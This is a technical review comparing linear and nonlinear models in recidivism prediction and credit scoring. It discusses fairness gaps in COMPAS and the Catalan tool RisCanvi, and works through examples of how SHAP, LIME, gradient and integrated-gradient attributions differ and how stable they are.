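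As with loan default, equal calibration and equal error rates conflict when groups have different arrest rates. Overall, COMPAS flagged 63% of the people who had a new arrest, and 61% of the people it flagged were arrested again. If both figures had been the same in each group, Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. This suggests that the difference in arrest rates explains about 16 of the 21 percentage points in the actual false positive gap.

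The dispute over COMPAS is poor evidence against nonlinear models, because COMPAS is supposed to be linear. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), its documentation describes a weighted sum of two age variables and several subscales, which summarise a 137-item questionnaire.

### The role of age

Rudin and colleagues doubted that the sum was linear in age. The formula is secret, so they looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores mostly belong to people with no criminal history, whose other inputs should add nothing. If the documentation were right, the lowest scores would fall on a straight line, but they fall more slowly at older ages. Each extra year lowers the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

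Researchers found no sign that the effect of age on a COMPAS score depends on criminal history. The score is therefore most likely a sum of nonlinear functions, each of a single input, which is also the form of a binned credit scorecard. The researchers could not confirm this because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use.

ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age and criminal record. Rudin and colleagues reject this figure because, they say, the regression behind it assumed that the score is linear in age. That isn't quite right, as ProPublica's published regression sorts people into three age bands, divided at 25 and 45. But a weaker form of the objection still holds. On the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted, the score falls by 0.82 between ages 25 and 45, while the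 regression treats everyone in that band as the same age. Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger than white ones, so the coefficient on race could include some of the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, so even a very simple model can be unfair in this sense. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, found that adding data on defendants' neighbourhoods to a model for the same county hardly improved its predictions but substantially widened the racial gaps in risk scores and false positive rates. A lender worried about group gaps might learn more by removing inputs one at a time than by comparing model classes.

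### Two inputs against 137

Dressel and Farid published the best-known comparison of models on the Broward data in 2018. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, their logistic regression with seven inputs predicted new arrests with 66.6% accuracy, against 65.4% for COMPAS. A second logistic regression using only age and the number of previous convictions reached 67%, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*. A nonlinear classifier did no better.

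Later results on the same data are broadly similar. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports accuracy of 68% for logistic regression and 65% for COMPAS. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) gave the same seven inputs to logistic regression and to boosted trees, and repeated the test 1,000 times. Bansak compared the predicted probabilities with the actual rates of new arrest and found that the boosted trees came slightly closer. Accuracy does not measure this kind of difference, and Friedman had warned that error rates would hide it.

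Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which models based on age and counts of past crimes, simple enough for a judge to memorise, predicted recidivism as well as complex models did. Wang and Han reached the same conclusion about both accuracy and fairness, using data from Florida and Kentucky. These results are about interpretable models, which need not be linear. For example, a short rule that counts two past offences against a 22-year-old but not against a 40-year-old is easy to read, but it is nonlinear because the effect of past offences depends on age.

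Seven of the studies reviewed in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* used generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and such a model performed best in five of them. The tally doesn't show how large the advantage was or how carefully each study had tuned the alternatives.

### Larger datasets

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) compared four models on records from the US National Institute of Justice, which the paper gives as 250,000 observations. The last column shows how much more often each model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black people who did not reoffend than for white people who did not.

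| Model | Type | Accuracy | Gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear | 65.6% | 4.2 points |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Linear | 71.5% | 7.1 points |
| Random forest | Nonlinear | 72.2% | 8.8 points |
| Boosted trees | Nonlinear | 73.7% | 5.4 points |

Boosted trees are 2.2 points more accurate than linear discriminant analysis and eight points more accurate than logistic regression. The smaller gap is the fairer estimate of what nonlinearity adds, because something probably went wrong with the logistic regression, perhaps in how the inputs were scaled. Two methods that fit a weighted sum to the same inputs normally have similar accuracy, but the two linear models here differ by six points.

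The size of the gap doesn't consistently depend on whether the model is linear or nonlinear either. The random forest and the boosted trees were both more accurate than linear discriminant analysis, but the random forest had a wider gap and the boosted trees had a narrower one.

The most careful recent comparison is from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 inputs, and an outside audit recommended replacing it with CatBoost, the boosted-tree method that did well in the credit benchmark. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested that advice on 17,542 releases from prison by comparing CatBoost with SLIM, a linear model that adds up whole-number points. They trained both models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in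 2019, which resembles real use more than a random split does.

Balanced accuracy in the next table is the average of the share of reoffenders a model flags and the share of non-reoffenders it clears. The last column is the largest difference in false positive rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | False positives | Reoffenders missed | Largest gap in false positives |
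|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points |
| SLIM | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points |
| 78 linear scores, lowest risk counts | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points |

RisCanvi's poor result is not evidence against linear models, because its designers had about a tenth as much training data and it flags so few people that a different cut-off alone might have raised its balanced accuracy. Comparing CatBoost with SLIM is more useful. CatBoost led by 2.3 points on the training data, but the two were nearly level on people released later. Hand found a similar pattern among the customers of a UK bank. Singh and Castillo conclude that their results undermine the case for replacing RisCanvi with a more complex model.

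The conclusion that SLIM also treats groups more equally is less secure. On the training data the order was reversed, with the largest gap between groups at 30.1 points for SLIM and 17.8 for CatBoost. Some of the groups are also small. Women account for under 4% of all releases, which suggests about 70 women in the test year, roughly half of whom would have reoffended. Their false positive rate would be estimated from the 35 or 40 who did not, giving it a standard error of about 8 points.

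The last row of the table comes from Singh and Castillo's search for linear scores that were almost as accurate as SLIM but had smaller gaps. They collected 78 such versions of SLIM. On average, two of these scores agree on 91% of prisoners, and most disagreements concern people near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo then gave each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 assigned. Compared with SLIM, this rule reduced false positives by 15 points but increased the share of reoffenders missed by 14 points. They defend that trade with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Lending has no such principle, and a lender that approved every applicant accepted by any of 78 models would have to pay for the extra defaults.

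Catalonia also has data on juvenile offenders. In 2019, Tolan and colleagues used them to compare the accuracy of logistic regression and neural networks, and their gaps by sex and nationality, with those of SAVRY, a structured assessment that includes human intervention, as *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Such gaps are hard to measure reliably on a dataset this small. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* uses 4,652 cases from it and sets aside a fifth for testing, or about 930 young people, of whom about 316 reoffended. Once divided into groups, these were so few that it was nearly impossible to say anything reliable about the model's fairness.

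### What carries over to credit

A nonlinear model can improve on a linear one only if the relationship between inputs and outcome is curved or the inputs interact. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states that machine learning can do far better than conventional methods when the relationships are complex, and about as well when they are simple. In justice data they tend to be simple. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues object to the 2018 study's comparison with human volunteers because nearly all of its seven inputs were already known to be strong predictors of reoffending. Preselected inputs also help a simple model perform about as well as a complex one. Seven inputs form only 21 pairs that could interact, whereas the 79 credit-file inputs in *Credit Scores* form 3,081.

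A nonlinear model has even less curvature to fit in the Catalan data, because each input takes only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Singh and Castillo also constrained CatBoost so that its predicted risk never fell as an input got worse. It therefore could not have learned a pattern like the one in Give Me Some Credit, where the default rate falls and then rises as utilisation increases.

Credit and recidivism data also differ in how they record outcomes. A lender knows whether a borrower missed a payment, but an arrest record leaves out every crime the police didn't solve. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in groups A and B reoffend, and the police arrest 32 of the 40 in group A but only 20 in group B. A model that predicted reoffending perfectly would flag 40 people in each group. Measured against arrests, its accuracy would be 92% in group A and 80% in group B, and its false positive rate would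 be 12% in group A (8 of the 68 people without an arrest) and 25% in group B (20 of 80). The perfect model would therefore appear to make mistakes and to treat group B unfairly. Such errors in the labels also limit measured accuracy, and a simple model may already be close to that limit. The Catalan label, a return to prison to serve a sentence, doesn't rely on arrests alone, but it still misses unsolved crimes.

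Justice researchers can report plain accuracy because new arrests are common, while credit researchers avoid it. This difference in measures makes the two sets of results look further apart than they are. In the 2026 credit benchmark, CatBoost raised the AUC from 0.715 to 0.750. If half of borrowers defaulted, and the scores of defaulters and repayers followed bell curves of equal width, the same improvement would raise accuracy from 65.6% to 68.3%. Boosted trees gained nearly that much over the better linear model in Joshi's data. A gain of that size would be hard to detect with 1,000 test cases, where an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of 1.5 points. The recidivism studies that found no advantage for nonlinear models are therefore weak evidence that lenders would find none.

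The findings about groups apply more easily to credit scoring. Default rates, like arrest rates, can differ between groups, and age and neighbourhood can stand in for race in a credit file too. But the recidivism datasets contain no interest rates, so they can't be used to test the effect that hurt minority borrowers most in the US mortgage study.

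## What a feature attribution means for each kind of model

A refused applicant usually wants to know which facts in their file led to the refusal. A feature attribution addresses this by giving each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), credit researchers study LIME and SHAP most, and other methods use gradients. For a linear model, simple arithmetic on the coefficients gives the main kinds of attribution. For a nonlinear model, the methods can identify different inputs as the most important, often because they measure different things.

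### Gradients and contributions

The linear model from the first section is log-odds = −2 + 0.8u + 0.6m, where u is credit utilisation, m is missed payments and 0 is the average borrower's value for each. The applicant has u = 1 and m = 2.

The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as one input rises and the others stay fixed. Here it is 0.8 for u and 0.6 for m for every applicant. A contribution compares the applicant with a baseline, such as the average borrower at (0, 0). Moving u from 0 to 1 adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and moving m from 0 to 2 adds 1.2. These contributions add up to the difference between the baseline's log-odds of −2 and the applicant's 0.

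Utilisation ranks first by gradient and missed payments rank first by contribution, even though the model is linear and both numbers are correct. An applicant needs the gradient to decide which input to lower by one standard deviation, and the contribution to understand why their score is worse than average.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses two investments to illustrate the difference between a feature's contribution to the output and the output's sensitivity to that feature. The investments' total value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, but an extra dollar earns far more in the second. The paper also says that the two kinds of attribution converge when the model is linear. That is true only in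 the sense that multiplying the gradient by the distance from the baseline gives the contribution, and the two can still rank features differently.

Contributions also depend on the baseline. If the lender compares the same applicant with a typical approved borrower at u = −1 and m = −0.5, utilisation contributes 1.6 and m contributes 1.5, so utilisation now ranks first.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which takes its formula from a method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with v(S), the model's average output when only the inputs in a set S are known. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe the usual way to compute it. The explainer keeps the applicant's values for the inputs in S, fills in the rest from a row of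 background data, such as a past borrower, and averages the model's output over many such rows. The SHAP value of input j is then

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S with j) − v(S))

where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The last bracket is what j adds once the inputs in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. A SHAP value is therefore the average amount that an input adds, over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

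In a linear model the order makes no difference. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so an unknown input simply enters v(S) at its background average. Adding input j replaces bⱼ × average(xⱼ) with bⱼxⱼ, and hence

v(S with j) − v(S) = bⱼ(xⱼ − average(xⱼ))

This is the same for every S, and the fractions add up to 1, so

φⱼ = bⱼ(xⱼ − average(xⱼ))

In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for linear regression, and the result carries over to logistic regression on the log-odds scale. For the applicant at (1, 2), the formula gives the 0.8 and 1.2 found above.

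Now add the interaction, so that log-odds = −2 + 0.8u + 0.6m + 0.5um, and keep the single baseline (0, 0):

| Known inputs | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | −2 |
| u only | −1.2 |
| m only | −0.8 |
| Both | 1 |

Utilisation adds 0.8 if it comes first and 1.8 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1.3. Missed payments add 1.2 or 2.2, so their SHAP value is 1.7. The product term equals 1 at this point, and SHAP splits it equally between the two inputs. The gradients are 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8 for utilisation and 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1 for missed payments. A lender using SHAP would tell this applicant that missed payments were the main factor, while a lender using gradients would say utilisation.

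Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The values add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more or the same. The theorem determines how to divide the value function v among the inputs, but not how to define v. Hwang and colleagues point out that changing the background data changes the values being estimated, so choosing a background is a modelling decision, not just a question of how accurate the approximation is.

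An exact calculation soon becomes slow as inputs are added, because 20 inputs have about a million subsets. Kernel SHAP works with any model, but it usually samples the subsets to save time, so its results can vary between runs. Tree SHAP is much faster because it uses the structure of tree ensembles.

### Integrated gradients and LIME

Integrated gradients also start from a baseline x′. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance travelled:

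IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the interaction model, the point a fraction α of the way along the path is (α, 2α). The gradient for u there is 0.8 + α, which averages 1.3 over the path. The gradient for m is 0.6 + 0.5α, which averages 0.85. Multiplying each average by the change in that feature, 1 for u and 2 for m, gives attributions of 1.3 and 1.7, which match the SHAP values.

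Integrated gradients and SHAP values don't always match. The small neural network in the first section gives this applicant the same PD, 73%, but its second node stays at zero until α reaches two thirds. Both gradients are 0.6 before that point and 1.8 after it, so both average 1.0. Integrated gradients assign 1.0 to u and 2.0 to m, while the SHAP values are 1.2 and 1.8.

| Attribution at (1, 2), for u and m | Linear model | With product term | Neural network |
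|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8, 0.6 | 1.8, 1.1 | 1.8, 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8, 1.2 | 1.3, 1.7 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| SHAP | 0.8, 1.2 | 1.3, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.8 |

LIME approximates the model near the applicant with a simpler one:

1. It generates many artificial applicants by changing the real one's inputs at random.
2. It runs the lender's model on each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the artificial applicants closest to the real one.
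4. It fits a linear model to the results and reports the coefficients.

If the artificial applicants lie symmetrically around (1, 2), LIME's coefficients for the interaction model are 1.8 and 1.1, the same as the gradients. For the network, both coefficients are close to 1.8 in a small neighbourhood and smaller in one wide enough to include points where the second node is off. LIME in this form therefore measures slopes rather than contributions.

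Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets contributions from the same kind of fit. It switches whole inputs on and off instead of changing them slightly, and chooses the weights so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. In the interaction model, the two coefficients must add up to 3, the full difference from the baseline, while staying as close as possible to the separate effects of 0.8 and 1.2. The fit splits the remaining 1 equally between them, which again gives 1.3 and 1.7.

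An experiment in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) illustrates the difference between slopes and contributions. It compared attributions before and after sorting age into bins. Age's SHAP value tended to change more when the predicted probability changed more, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME the correlation was about 0.10. A weak correlation would be expected if LIME's attribution is a slope, because the intercept of its fitted line can absorb a change in the level of the prediction. The experiment can't rule out that LIME's greater random variation hid a similar effect.

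No single list of numbers can both depend only on the local slopes and add up to the output for every model. In the neural network, both gradients are 1.8 wherever both nodes are on, but the log-odds vary across that region, so numbers based only on the gradients can't add up to the log-odds throughout it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves a general version of this result.

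### Correlated inputs and the probability scale

Filling in unknown inputs from background rows treats them as unrelated to the known ones. In real credit files, people with high utilisation also tend to have missed payments, so the filled-in applicants may be unlike any real borrower. The alternative is to predict the unknown inputs from the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, then offer independence as an assumption that simplifies the calculation.

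The choice matters even for the linear model. Suppose u and m are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Someone with u = 1 has an expected m of 0.5, and someone with m = 2 has an expected u of 1. The expected log-odds are −2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.9 given only u = 1, and −2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0 given only m = 2. The SHAP values become 0.55 for utilisation and 1.45 for missed payments, instead of 0.8 and 1.2. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes how correlation between inputs shifts attribution from one to another in linear models generally.

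An input that the model ignores can also have a nonzero SHAP value. If the coefficient of u were zero, utilisation would still have a SHAP value of 0.15, because it helps to predict m. Similarly, race could have a nonzero SHAP value even if its coefficient were zero. An analyst studying who defaults might find that informative, but a lender explaining how its model scored an applicant should fill in the missing inputs independently of the known ones.

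When two inputs are near duplicates, the data barely determine which one the model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that no complete ranking of collinear inputs can be both faithful and stable. Which of two collinear inputs ranks first is effectively random and can change when the model is retrained.

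The scale of the output matters as well. On the probability scale, the gradient of logistic regression is

bⱼ × PD × (1 − PD)

In a linear classifier with a logistic output, the gradient of the probability of default (PD) with respect to a feature is the feature's coefficient multiplied by PD × (1 − PD). Utilisation has a coefficient of 0.8, so its gradient is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for the applicant with a PD of 50% and 0.08 for the average borrower, whose PD is 12%. The gradients therefore vary from person to person, but the ranking of the features by gradient stays the same because PD × (1 − PD) multiplies every coefficient equally.

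On the probability scale, an input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added, even though the model has no interaction on the log-odds scale. As the first section showed, raising u from 0 to 1 adds 11 percentage points when m = 0 and 19 when m = 2. Utilisation's SHAP value is the average of the two, about 15 points, and the value for missed payments is about 23. Adding both to the baseline of 12% gives the predicted probability of 50%.

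### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses two measures of it. One is ground-truth fidelity, which applies to models with coefficients, such as logistic regression. It is the share of the explanation's top k inputs that are also among the k inputs with the largest coefficients.

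Prediction-gap fidelity works for any model that outputs a probability. The tester adds a little random noise to every input outside the explanation's top k and records the average absolute change in the predicted probability. If the top k are the inputs that matter, noise in the others should barely change the prediction, so a smaller gap indicates a better explanation.

Both measures give higher scores to explanations that report slopes than to those that report contributions. In the linear model, utilisation has the largest coefficient, but missed payments has a higher SHAP value for the applicant at (1, 2). With k = 1, SHAP therefore scores zero on ground-truth fidelity, even though its values are exactly correct as contributions.

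The same happens with the prediction gap in the interaction model. SHAP ranks m highest, so the tester disturbs u, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the PD by 2.8 percentage points on average. The gradient ranks u highest, so the tester disturbs m, which moves the PD by only 1.7 points. The gradient scores better because gradients describe the effect of small disturbances.

Dai and colleagues measured larger prediction gaps for a neural network than for logistic regression on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset of student grades, and took this as a sign that the network's explanations were less faithful. Some of the difference could come from the models themselves, because a steeper model reacts more to the same noise even if the explanation has picked the right inputs.

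*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) proposes a more suitable standard for contributions. The log-odds in logistic regression are a sum of terms, one per input, and the study compares attributions with the terms for the individual case instead of with the coefficients alone. This gives a correct set of attributions for each applicant, but only for models that break down into such a sum.

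### Judging a network by the weights of a regression

A neural network has no coefficients to check its explanations against. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) therefore compared a small network's attributions with the weights of a logistic regression, which they treated as the true importance of each input. They trained both models on 23 inputs from home-equity credit applications published by the scoring company FICO.

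Integrated gradients and the regression gave the same top seven inputs. DeepLIFT, which compares each node's activity with its activity for a reference applicant, shared six of the seven. LIME shared two, about as many as would be expected from picking seven of the 23 inputs at random. Modarres and colleagues took the results as some evidence that attribution methods are reliable.

The evidence depends on whether the regression's weights accurately describe the network. Both models were 73% accurate, but two models can reach the same accuracy while using the features differently. If the network had learned an interaction that the regression lacked, a faithful explanation of the network should differ from the regression's weights. A program that ignored the network and gave those weights as the explanation for every applicant would still have received a perfect score.

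The inputs also overlap. One counts credit inquiries in the last six months, and another counts the same inquiries but leaves out the past week. The regression could split its weight between the two in many ways with little effect on its predictions, so its top seven inputs aren't a firm standard even for the regression itself.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, ran a cleaner test by explaining logistic regression itself, so that the weights belonged to the model they were explaining. They ranked the inputs by attribution for each test case and calculated the average rank correlation with the weights, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

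| Data | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Forged banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

Each linear SHAP value is a weight times the feature's distance from its average, and that distance is positive for some people and negative for others. Even exact SHAP values would therefore often have a low average correlation with the weights. Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's true behaviour at all, but their result seems to be stronger evidence that contributions should not be judged against weights than that SHAP misdescribes the model.

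Potyka and colleagues have a good argument for gradients when the user wants to know about small changes. They proved that, for a smooth model with continuous inputs, the gradient is the only attribution whose error shrinks faster than the change itself. SHAP is therefore necessarily less faithful than the gradient by that definition.

Contributions needn't follow the weights, so the perfect match for integrated gradients in the FICO study is probably due to averaging. Modarres and colleagues ranked the inputs by how often each was important across applicants. This evens out individual applicants' distances from the baseline, so inputs with large weights tend to rank highest. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) warns against confusing explanations of single cases with a single importance ranking for a whole dataset. Agreement on the overall ranking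 is weak evidence that any one applicant got the right reasons.

LIME's poor result is harder to explain, since LIME followed the weights closely in the tests by Potyka and colleagues. The network may have relied on different inputs than the regression did, or LIME may have described the network badly. Modarres and colleagues raise the same question and leave it to later research.

In the second experiment, changing the reference applicant could alter an explanation as much as changing the applicant's own profile. Credit scoring has no obvious reference applicant. The network gave the average applicant a 59% chance of being high-risk, and someone with no credit history nearly 100%. If the person with no credit history were the reference, almost any refused applicant's file would look like a list of points in their favour. A reference applicant at exactly 50% would show what pushed the refused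 applicant over the threshold, but a comparison with that person, who has one delinquency and two recent inquiries, would mean little to a customer.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much explanation methods disagree on four classes of model. They used German Credit and a COMPAS file of 4,937 defendants with seven inputs, in which the label was COMPAS's own risk rating. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to logistic regression and a neural network. They applied only LIME and Kernel SHAP to the tree ensembles, which have no usable gradients.

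| Model | Accuracy, COMPAS | Accuracy, German Credit | Disagreement between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% | Present on both datasets |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% | Similar to logistic regression or stronger |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% | Similar to boosted trees |
| Boosted trees | 83% | 69% | Similar to random forest |

For the network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. With only seven inputs, the researchers could compute exact Shapley values from all 128 subsets, so sampling error in SHAP did not cause the disagreement.

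They suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model, because a complicated model is harder to approximate with a simple one. Their results are consistent with that, but complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the same pairs of gradient methods agreed or disagreed whichever model they explained. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at nearby points, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

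In logistic regression, the division between slopes and contributions follows from the algebra. A lender that switches from a network to logistic regression and keeps using several explainers will still get conflicting attributions, but it can work out why they conflict because it can calculate both kinds from the coefficients.

The number of inputs seems to matter as well. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, with 20 inputs, than on COMPAS, with seven. In lending data with 17 inputs, Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten across the whole dataset, while two random lists of ten would share about six. The two methods' rankings of those eight inputs had a correlation of only 0.43, which was not statistically significant. LIME's top input, owning a home outright, came eleventh in SHAP's list.

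Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts at work. In a separate survey, 14 people described how they dealt with them. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as preferring a newer method or one with a well-documented software package, and five had no way to choose. The other two suggested measuring fidelity, which can favour one kind of attribution.

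### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is with neural networks, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if its attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

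Suppose two models of the log-odds each have a single input, with f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². The baseline is x = 0 and the applicant has x = 1. Both models rise by 1 between the baseline and the applicant, so a complete method has to give x a contribution of 1 in each. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so if the applicant lowers x a little, the risk falls under f and rises under g. Someone who sees only the contribution can't tell which will happen.

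This problem doesn't arise for linear models because g isn't linear. If the user knows that the model is linear, a contribution of 1 over a distance of 1 means that the slope is 1 everywhere.

Real credit data contain curves of this kind. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, borrowers who used a little of their available credit became seriously delinquent less often than those who used almost none. If a model fits this pattern, its attributions will show that a little utilisation lowers a borrower's predicted risk. A borrower would be wrong to infer that the model would predict even lower risk at zero utilisation.

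The theorem proves that these methods *can* fail, but not how often they fail on working credit models. A lender can also rule out curves like g by constraining its model so that predicted risk never falls as an input gets worse, as Singh and Castillo did with CatBoost. The direction of a contribution measured from a single baseline then shows which way to move the input, though its size still doesn't show how much a small change would help.

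Gradients are not complete in this sense, so this theorem doesn't cover them, but they describe only the effect of small changes. To find out how the model's output would change if the applicant paid off half their card debt, the lender can change that input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct evaluation once the user has defined a concrete task, and note that it can outperform more complex attribution methods.

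Bilodeau and colleagues assume complicated models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead. For the FICO data, that could mean one number for recent inquiries as a whole, which would also remove the arbitrary split between the two overlapping inquiry counts.

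### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. According to Dai and colleagues' summary of her argument, explanations added afterwards tend to be too unfaithful to the model to be very useful. The reasoning is that an explanation that matched the model for every applicant would be equivalent to the model, so the lender could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some applicants, who have no way of knowing that it is.

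The usual reply to Rudin's advice is that complex models are often more accurate, which both Dai and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues give as the reason people try to explain them. The strength of this reply depends on how much accuracy the complex model adds. On the FICO data, the network and the regression were equally accurate. On German Credit, logistic regression scored four points higher than the network that Krishna and colleagues tested, although with 200 test cases the difference may be chance. In either case, a lender would lose no measurable accuracy by following Rudin's advice. The reply is stronger for TabPFN-3, which led the 2026 benchmark, at least until someone tests it against a properly built scorecard.

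A defender of SHAP could also object that an attribution is not meant to copy the model. The values of 1.3 and 1.7 in the interaction example are exact, and together they give the applicant's correct log-odds. They omit how the model treats other applicants, but that doesn't make them wrong. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger against simplified approximations of a model than against exact contributions.

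This answers the objection that feature attributions are false better than the objection that they are of limited use. An applicant can receive the exact contribution of a feature and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to change, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows. With the coefficients of a linear model, the applicant could work out the gradient, each feature's contribution relative to any baseline, and the effect of any change. With an opaque model, they would have to ask the lender to run each case.

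## How stable the attributions are

An applicant who asks twice why a lender refused them may get different answers because their data changed slightly, or because the lender reran its explainer or retrained its model. When the data change slightly, attributions for logistic regression change less than those for a neural network. A lender can also compute attributions for logistic regression without the random sampling that makes answers vary between runs. The advantage of linear models is less clear after retraining. In a 2026 study of freight shipments, tree ensembles kept the same leading inputs more reliably than a linear model did.

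### Three kinds of variation

People use the word "stability" for several things that have different causes. In the narrow sense, an attribution is stable if very similar applicants get very similar attributions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of this in 2018, which Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, write as a ratio:

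instability at x = largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for applicant x, and x′ is any very similar applicant who gets the same decision. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Rerun variation is the change when the lender runs the same explainer again on the same model and applicant. Hwang and colleagues measure it for each input j by averaging over all pairs of runs r and s:

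rerun variation of input j = average of |φⱼ(run r) − φⱼ(run s)|

Retraining variation has the same form, but f and g are now two models that the lender trained with different random seeds or on different samples:

retraining variation of input j = average of |φⱼ(model f) − φⱼ(model g)|

A comparison of attributions between two models, f and g, has to use the same random choices in the explainer for both. Otherwise, the result mixes variation from the explainer with variation from the models. Because applicants usually see a short ranked list of inputs, many studies count how often the top inputs change instead of averaging the differences in attribution size.

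### Straight lines, curves and kinks

The linear model from the first section, log-odds = −2 + 0.8u + 0.6m, has gradients of 0.8 and 0.6 for every applicant, so the numerator of the instability ratio is zero for gradient attributions. Each SHAP value changes in proportion to the change in its feature. Raising utilisation (u) by 0.01 raises its SHAP value by 0.008 and does not change the value for missed payments (m), so the ratio never exceeds 0.8.

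The small neural network from the same section behaves differently because its second node switches on when u + m passes 2. An applicant with u = 1 and m = 0.99 has gradients of 0.6 for both inputs, and one with m = 1.01 has gradients of 1.8. Their PDs are almost the same, at 30.9% and 31.4%, but the instability ratio is about 85. The ratio has no upper limit because the gradients jump by the same amount however close the two applicants are. SHAP values measured from the baseline (0, 0) change by less than 0.02 between these applicants, so the kink affects them far less than it affects the gradients. Smooth curvature also changes gradients less than a kink does. In the model with the product term 0.5um, the same change in m moves the gradient for u by only 0.01.

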